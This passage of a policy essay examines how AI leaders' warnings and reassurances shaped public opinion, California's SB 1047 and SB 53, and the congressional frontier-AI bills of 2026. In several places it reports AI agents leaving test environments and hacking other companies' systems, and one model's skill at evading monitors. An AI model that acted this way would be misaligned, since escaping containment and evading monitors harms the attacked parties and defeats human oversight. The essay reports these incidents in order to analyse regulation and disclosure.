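But the formula assumes simple random samples. Pollsters have to weight their answers because some groups are harder to reach, and weighting makes estimates less precise. AP-NORC, for example, reports a margin of 2.9 points for its 2,140 respondents, about 1.4 times the 2.1 points that the simple formula gives. If YouGov's margin grows by the same factor, it becomes about 3.1 points, and the fall no longer exceeds it. Rounding adds more doubt, because each total is the sum of two rounded figures, so the unrounded difference between the samples could be anywhere from one point to five.

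The polls therefore don't establish that concern fell, though a large rise between April and November is unlikely. The statement could still have had an effect, either by raising concern for a few weeks or by preventing a bigger fall.

### Experiments with messages

In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a message. If the groups that do and don't see it are large, they should be alike in everything else, so a difference in their answers is evidence of the message's effect.

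The best-known experiment on AI warnings tested a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reports three online studies with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

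Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point while the rest did not change. The effect is modest, but participants had seen only five headlines. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

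Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first study, the warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

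The distraction complaint could still apply to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that the result concerns individuals and leaves open whether extinction warnings change what institutions fund and regulate. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, ministers have limited time, and attention to one issue could leave less for the other.

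Warnings may also change beliefs without making people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), a team from advocacy groups and a campaign agency, tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which would build support for regulation. Existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise people, across all demographic groups, and risks to jobs and children were the most likely. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find an AI takeover too remote from their own lives. They also note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. The test predates the Hugging Face attack, which has made rogue AI less abstract.

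A study without a control group can report a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and their initial estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Some may also have given a higher answer after the talk because they felt it was expected. The rise shows that a long discussion can change the views of an interested audience, but not how the general public would respond to an essay or a television interview.

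### Does it matter who gives the warning?

These studies varied the message or measured one event, so they can't show whether a warning from Amodei persuades people more than the same words from a professor or an official. Older research on other subjects suggests that the speaker matters. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but attributed them to different sources, some that the students trusted and some that they distrusted. They credited an article on atomic submarines, for instance, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. With trusted sources, a net 23% of opinions moved towards the article's conclusion, compared with 7% for distrusted ones. About four weeks later the gap had vanished, apparently because students remembered the argument better than its source.

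How persuasive a statement is also depends on whose interest it serves. Elaine Walster and colleagues found in 1966 that a criminal persuaded readers much better when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. By that logic, a developer's warning about its own product should be unusually persuasive, unless listeners regard it as advertising, and a chip maker's reassurance should be less persuasive. But results from mid-century students may not apply unchanged to AI.

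Testing this directly wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could show people the same warning, attributed at random to an AI executive, an independent scientist or a government agency, and do the same with a reassurance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support for regulation between two versions, they would need about 1,600 people per version. They should question the same people again a month later, since the gap Hovland and Weiss found had closed by then.

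### Jobs and extinction

People who expect AI to reduce jobs don't necessarily fear AI itself, though writers often use figures about jobs as evidence that they do. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Someone who gave that answer might still find it absurd that AI could cause human extinction. The two worries can also move in opposite directions. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March 2025, while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry.

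Broad answer categories cause similar confusion. Navigator found that 44% of people put safety and security among their top two concerns about AI, but that category combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. A person who chose it may have been thinking of phone scams. Quinnipiac asked a more useful question in September and found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing so. Amodei's argument for pacing relies heavily on the danger from autonomous agents, which was the less common worry.

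### Do warnings frighten people away from AI?

Huang thinks pessimism does damage, and one way it could do so is by discouraging people from using a useful technology. In June he told Boak, "I would advocate that everybody use AI", and compared public fears with early hostility to cars.

AI use grew as warnings became more common, which suggests that the warnings were not driving people away. Separate Pew surveys found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023, less than two months after the extinction statement, to 34% in early 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reported that AI use had increased over the previous year while views of it had soured. By February 2026, 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly, according to YouGov (2026).

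Huang's account fits young adults especially badly. YouGov found that they were more likely than older people to have used AI, but *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that they are also the most likely to think it will be bad for society and for them personally.

Some figures support him. Navigator found that 58% of people who rarely or never use AI were more anxious than hopeful about it, compared with 26% of frequent users. YouGov (2026) found in March that most people who hadn't used AI expected its effects on society to be negative. But the cause is unclear. Fear may keep people from trying AI, or trying it may reduce their fear, and people who already like technology may both use AI more and worry about it less.

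People who fear extinction in particular don't seem to avoid AI. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Huang were right. However, the frequent users may have been early enthusiasts who followed the debate closely, so the gap might be smaller now.

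Growth in use doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because use might have grown faster without the warnings. Researchers could test this by showing warnings to a random half of a group and recording how much everyone in the group used AI over the next month. For now, little evidence supports the claim that warnings keep large numbers of people from using AI.

### Does reassurance breed complacency?

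Huang's critics worry about the opposite effect, that people who hear there is no danger will stop demanding protection. There is little sign of this in the polls. After months of his reassurances, 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were at least somewhat important. This doesn't rule out an effect, just as rising concern doesn't prove that warnings work. Support might have been higher without his reassurances, though at 91% it had little room to rise.

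Complacency could more easily affect how much priority people give to the danger. About a quarter of the voters in The Argument's poll thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't list it as a top issue. Reassurance is a possible explanation, but a weak one, since these voters still thought extinction was likely. They may think that nobody can do anything about it, or that it is too distant to matter as much as immediate concerns such as food prices.

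The experiments don't answer the question either. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants headlines about AI's benefits, but saying that AI may cure diseases is different from saying that it can't cause a catastrophe. A fair test would show participants Huang's claim that the chance of the world ending by 2030 is zero, and then measure whether they still wanted companies to pay for independent safety tests.

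## Tracing the effect on law and policy

Executives also speak to lawmakers directly, and what they say can change a law even if most voters never hear it. Lawmaking produces dated drafts, letters and testimony, so a company's influence on a bill is easier to trace than its influence on public opinion.

### How to trace influence

A good start is to compare a company's public statements with its lobbying on the same bill. American companies must report every quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying and which bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to say which side they took. A reader has to find the company's position elsewhere, such as in a letter to the bill's sponsor or a leaked draft.

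Comparing successive drafts of a law or policy often helps show a company's influence. If a dated letter from a company requests a change and the next draft includes it, the company probably had some effect, though this is less certain if universities and trade groups wanted the same change. Officials sometimes cite a company's argument too, but a senator may quote a chief executive to support a decision the senator had already made.

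The hardest part is working out what lawmakers would have done if the company had said nothing. It helps to list what they had proposed before the company spoke, and to look for other causes. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, gave both Amodei and Congress a reason to want rules, so Congress might have written them without hearing from him.

### Altman and licensing

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He also recommended independent audits.

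A month later, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. OpenAI could defend both positions, since Altman wanted licences for much more capable models. But the testimony alone would have misled a senator about how much regulation OpenAI was willing to accept at the time.

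In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a legislative framework that included a licensing body, as Altman had proposed. Microsoft and the psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness at the hearing, had also called for a new agency, so the idea can't be credited to Altman alone. Congress didn't pass the framework.

OpenAI then moved away from licensing. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect companies from state AI laws if they worked with the federal government voluntarily. On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was leading, and Altman still accepted that there should be some rules. But a licence is a form of prior approval, so his answer was a real change from 2023.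 Republicans had taken control of the Senate and the White House in between, which may explain the change better than any new evidence about AI.

By June 2026 OpenAI was again asking for a larger government role. Its governance blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, and have it measure recursive self-improvement. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint lists obligations that have to be introduced in order, without stating what each one requires first. For example, a law can't usefully require comparable safety reports until somebody has decided how to make them comparable.

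OpenAI later supported the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. It would require more of OpenAI than Altman seemed to want in 2025, but it would also create the single federal rulebook the company had wanted all along. Trahan's November revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, so OpenAI's position on that version would be a much better test of how much regulation it will accept.

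If a regulator had to approve each step, the capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would be close to the licensing Altman recommended in 2023.

### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks from such models. Musk supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign it.

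Anthropic's influence on the bill is the easiest to trace. In July 2024 it wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. In August the legislature did both, at least in part, and Wiener said the amendments reflected Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", without fully endorsing it. So Anthropic weakened the bill, though it may also have improved the bill's chances of becoming law.

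Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Industry opponents and some academics had made similar arguments. Newsom vetoed roughly one in six of the bills he received that year, so industry opposition is a plausible cause of the veto but not the only one.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended transparency and outside verification. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

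| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
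| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with a federal agency. The final law allows state officials to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's. This is a small part of what OpenAI asked for, but other companies also wanted consistent rules.

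The legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits, starting in 2030, from an earlier draft of SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had backed transparency laws because detailed rules written too early might have missed the real risks. He also took credit for helping to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law does require annual audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

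SB 53 has already affected the drafting of federal legislation. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 used the same thresholds. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing its law to matter well beyond the state.

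### Nvidia, chip exports and the president

What Nvidia says in public mostly matches its lobbying. In January 2025 it publicly attacked a Biden administration rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and the Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. Congress left it out of the December 2025 defence bill, and Huang said that was wise.

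Huang has unusual access to Trump. According to Boak, Huang told the Associated Press that the president "calls me in the middle of the night" about jobs, industry and national security. Trump also had Air Force One pick Huang up in Alaska on the way to a state visit to China.

The effect of this access is harder to show. Huang first dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago in the spring of 2025. That April the government told Nvidia it would need licences to sell its H20 chip to China. In July Huang met Trump again, and the government then said it would grant the licences. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there too, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

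Huang probably helped bring about the July reversal, but others were pushing in the same direction. Sacks had also been arguing inside the White House that Chinese developers should depend on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade agreement over Chinese rare-earth magnets. It did not lead to the sales Huang wanted, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

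Huang has also opposed state AI laws. On 3 December 2025 he said at the Capitol that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Eight days later Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. But Trump had already demanded a single federal standard in November, so the timing is weak evidence that Huang persuaded him.

When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Huang said officials should be "very specific about the risk" before setting export controls. He asked for the same caution when the controls affected his own products.

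Huang's influence in Congress has since suffered. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of both parties attacked him in early December 2026 at hearings about Nvidia chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his earlier statement that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips it shipped to Megaspeed, and later accused him of lying to Congress. Her accusation is unproven, but it shows how a reassurance given in an interview can become a legal problem when a senator asks about it at a hearing.

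The scandal could also help Anthropic's side of the export debate. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security Act would address diversion directly by requiring exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. If Congress passes it, the evidence about Megaspeed may be a bigger reason than Amodei's essay.

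### The June 2026 executive order

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step but wanted binding tests and a power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against using that power for political favouritism.

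On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut off all public access to them. The models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded in October that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

That conclusion seems right. A company can legally decline a voluntary review, but after 12 June it knows the government has other ways to stop a release. The system lacks the protections a licensing law would normally offer, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

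Anthropic's warnings may have helped produce this system. Amodei wrote in June that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had shown that AI posed very real risks to cybersecurity. Officials who believed him had a reason to want access to models before release. But they could also have reached the same view by testing the model themselves, so his words were probably not the only cause.

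### Trump, Sacks and the call to slow down

The president rejected Amodei's September argument, posting that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". According to Hong, the president also phoned Huang during a presentation to say much the same. Sacks dared the companies to slow down alone and later dismissed Amodei's legislative plan as regulatory capture. Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to the headline of TechRadar's September article.

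The White House therefore responded with the voluntary accord of 29 September. Trump's position on catastrophe resembles Huang's, but he may have reached it without Huang's influence. Trump had opposed most AI regulation since returning to office, and a slowdown would have conflicted with his aim of staying ahead of China.

The president's administration had withheld two models from the public in June over security concerns, which doesn't fit the word "hoax" very well. Officials may worry about hackers and foreign governments without believing that AI will escape human control, but that doesn't resolve the conflict, because the president's phrase "all other things bad" dismisses both dangers.

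### What changed in Congress

Members of Congress were much more receptive. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was glad the biggest AI companies wanted regulation. He called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. This is a clear case of an official repeating a company's idea, although Schiff added that he had been hearing about existential threats from AI for years.

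Two days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. A bipartisan group of House members also asked their leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

Much of this work had begun earlier, however. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. They introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. The same day, two other House members proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills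 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Congress would therefore probably have debated frontier AI that autumn even if Amodei had said nothing. The drafts are better evidence of what the September call may have added.

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, changed the most. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the June draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill still promised uniform national standards. None of the three main proposals in December would preempt stronger state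 laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that technology companies had lost the preemption fight in the Senate and in Connecticut, a defeat for much of the industry despite its hard lobbying.

Pacing is the clearest new idea. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to address pacing and recursive self-improvement directly. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Amodei had put pacing at the centre of the debate two months before they published their outline, so he probably influenced it. But the sponsors also had other reasons. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs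 cited models that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies, and Beyer cited the recent incidents and expert warnings.

The incidents probably did more than the companies to make legislation urgent, while the companies supplied some of its specific measures. Their effects are harder to separate because the companies called for pacing in the same year as the incidents.

### Anthropic's private draft

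Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed it was genuine. A spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had been advocating since June.

*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's reporting, describes a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The bill would also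 preempt some state laws.

The draft's test for blocking a model is weaker than the one used in aviation-style regulation, which Amodei had called for in June. Regulators can ground an airplane because its maker hasn't shown that it is safe, without proving that a crash is imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the bill arguably made it legally harder to block a dangerous model.

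The draft is good evidence that Anthropic was asking lawmakers for less than a reader of Amodei's essays would expect. Anthropic could defend this by saying that a narrow power is harder to abuse, which is a reasonable concern for a company that had just had two models taken offline. A modest bill might also have a better chance of passing.

Six weeks later Amodei published a stronger outline. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas", and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. He may have changed his mind, or responded to critics of the leaked draft. Jacobs had described her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" 11 days before the outline appeared, so Congress may have influenced Anthropic on this point.

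### Amodei's five principles and the three bills

Amodei's November outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. By early December, three proposals were competing in Congress. Trahan's office summarised her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act became a full discussion draft on 2 December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time.

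| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Part of a required evaluation system, without binding federal safety standards | Part of the approval process | Required safety frameworks, and models must meet government standards |
| Testing and auditing | By independent organisations | By independent organisations | By the government |
| Embedded evaluators | Doesn't rely on government evaluators inside companies | Doesn't rely on government evaluators inside companies | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models before internal or external use |
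| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | No direct measure | No direct measure | CAISI can require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research |
| Pacing | No direct measure | No direct measure | CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop models |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes, including emergency orders |
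| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's outline and in some ways goes further. Under the act, CAISI could impose something like the 60- to 90-day wait between models that Amodei suggested, or a much stricter limit. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Amodei wants liability to depend on whether a company failed to take reasonable care, so Anthropic may want to change the liability provision.

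Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that period. An agency writing rules in 2027 would have to cover systems it couldn't yet test.

None of the three proposals is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and it has just one Republican sponsor. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay. So far, the call to slow down has visibly affected what members of Congress propose, but it has not changed federal law.

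### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal lobbying reports show how quickly AI companies expanded their work in Washington. These are rounded totals from the companies' filings.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24 million | $26 million |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | $5 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $3 million |

Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI, such as privacy and children's safety. The other three companies also lobby on matters like energy and government contracts, so none of these totals measures spending for or against safety rules. The totals also exclude spending on state lobbying, including companies' lobbying over SB 1047 and SB 53.

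Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money to candidates. It opposes what it calls a patchwork of state AI laws and wants a national framework. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million that year. They gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

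In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and works with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced the gift itself. Meta has funded separate super PACs that focus on state elections.

On these figures, Leading the Future raised about six times as much in 2025 as Anthropic donated in February. The comparison is incomplete because Public First Action has other donors and both groups kept raising money in 2026. Transformer expects AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed spending in the 2026 midterms.

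Brockman's donations complicate his public position. In November he and Altman asked for shared limits on superintelligence, yet he had helped fund a campaign against states that were regulating AI while Congress did nothing. He donated as an individual, and a person can consistently want federal limits and oppose state ones. But until Congress passes a law, defeating state rules leaves companies with fewer limits.

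Campaign money can also affect AI law without changing anyone's view of AI. Leading the Future's first targets included Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Its advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and the company's contracts with immigration authorities. Other politicians could still conclude that sponsoring an AI bill would bring expensive attacks. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing how legislators in targeted and untargeted districts voted before and after the advertisements.

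### When companies' disclosures become evidence

Regulators can also use what companies publish about their own failures. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News, it asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

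Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents left test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the law's research exemption prevents the Commission from acting on such tests.

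A company that reads this news might decide to publish less next time. Suppose it expects to lose *D* by disclosing an incident. If it hides the incident instead, there is a probability *q* that somebody finds out, and it then loses *H*. A company that cares only about money will disclose when:

*D* < *qH*

If disclosure would cost a company $10 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the loss from being caught has to exceed $100 million for disclosure to be the less expensive choice. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small on its own, though lost customers and lawsuits would add to the loss.

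Regulators can encourage candour by reducing *D* or increasing *H*. American aviation regulators reduce *D*. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. AI regulators could similarly reduce penalties for companies that report an incident promptly and fix its cause, and punish concealment much more severely.

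Full immunity would be a mistake. Hugging Face had already made the July intrusion public, so OpenAI's later report wasn't entirely voluntary. The company whose servers were attacked also has a claim to compensation, no matter how honest the attacker's developer is afterwards.

The investigations haven't stopped companies from publishing unflattering results. In November, for example, after the FTC's subpoenas, OpenAI published its findings about GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at evading monitors. But if companies have started to leave out other incidents, the public is likely to learn of it only through mandatory reporting, whistleblowers or evaluators with inside access.
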